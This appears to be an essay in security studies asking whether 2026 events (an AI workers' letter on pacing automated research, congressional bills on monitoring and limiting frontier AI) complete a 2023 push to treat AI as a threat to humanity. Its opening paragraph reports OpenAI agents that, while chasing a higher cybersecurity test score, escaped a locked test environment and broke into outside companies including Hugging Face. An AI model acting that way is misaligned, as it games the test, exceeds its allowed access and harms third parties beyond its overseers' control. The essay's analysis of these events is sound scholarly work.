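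On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day.

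The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they feared AI systems would design their successors faster than anyone could understand or control. Of the four events, this one comes closest to having humanity as its referent object, because the danger does not come from a rival country and the remedy is international. But Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Drake Thomas, a signatory from Anthropic, was much blunter. In a comment reproduced in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%.

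Like the extinction statement, the letter is milder than some of its signatories' beliefs. The employees asked for the means to slow down later if they had to, which neither of the famous texts of 2023 requested. Dario Amodei signed this time. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he told a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The pause followed a security breach rather than an appeal from scientists, but it weakens the claim that the companies, as an audience, will never accept a pause.

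By December three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They had earlier circulated a longer draft. ArcaMax quotes the head of a safety group who praised that draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because it would override state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards.

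Transformer also describes the other two proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

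The record for the FRONTIER Act is mixed on the referent object. One supporting group, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised it in national terms, for protecting Americans while preserving their country's leadership in AI. But a system beyond anyone's control would endanger other people too, so the technology can be the threat even when the people legislators promise to protect are Americans. The powers described in the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would serve either object, so the classification would depend on the sponsors' reasons.

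The proposals also differ in kind from the June directive because they would create lasting rules after open debate, which fits riskification better than emergency politics. Requiring approval before release could even be ordinary regulation, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth comes closest to what the signatories of the pause letter wanted from governments. If Congress passed it, China would also have to accept the limit before the macrosecuritization was complete.

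### Completing an old claim or making a new one

If Congress passed such a limit in 2027 and China agreed to match it, someone who called 2023 an incomplete macrosecuritization would say that governments had completed it. A sceptic could answer that the 2023 warnings had failed and that new warnings in 2026 and 2027 had succeeded.

The philosophy of speech acts offers a limited analogy. A bet exists only once somebody accepts it. If I offer you a bet today and you accept next week, we have made one bet. If you refuse and I return three years later with different terms, your acceptance then applies to the second offer. Similarly, later acceptance completes the 2023 move only if the claim is still substantially the same and the audience has not already rejected it.

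The executive order and the export controls fail the first part of this test. They protect the United States from hackers and foreign armed forces, so even if officials had become as frightened as Hinton, they would have feared a different threat. The measures also have a more recent cause, since Bullock links the change in Washington to Mythos.

The July letter is much closer to the 2023 warnings. It shares some of the same people and the fear of losing control, although the demand has changed. Requiring an identical demand would be too strict. Campaigners against nuclear weapons changed their proposals many times over several decades, and Buzan and Wæver still treat their campaigns as one long macrosecuritization. But the employees were reacting to new evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had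 already called for a coordinated slowdown on 4 June because AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight. In 2023, this was a prediction about systems nobody had built.

The choice changes the deadline. Under the biological weapons timetable, a move that began in 2023 has until late 2027. If the July letter began a new move, the same four years would run until the summer of 2030. Supporters could escape any deadline by treating each new letter as the start of a new move, or claim any success by treating that success as the end of the old one. They should have to decide whether a letter starts a new move before they know the result.

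The answer may also differ between audiences. The Trump administration dismissed such concerns in 2025, so if it accepts a limit later, the people who persuaded it in 2026 deserve most of the credit. China, however, neither accepted nor refused a limit on its own developers in 2023, so if it eventually accepts one, it could still be answering the question the scientists asked that year.
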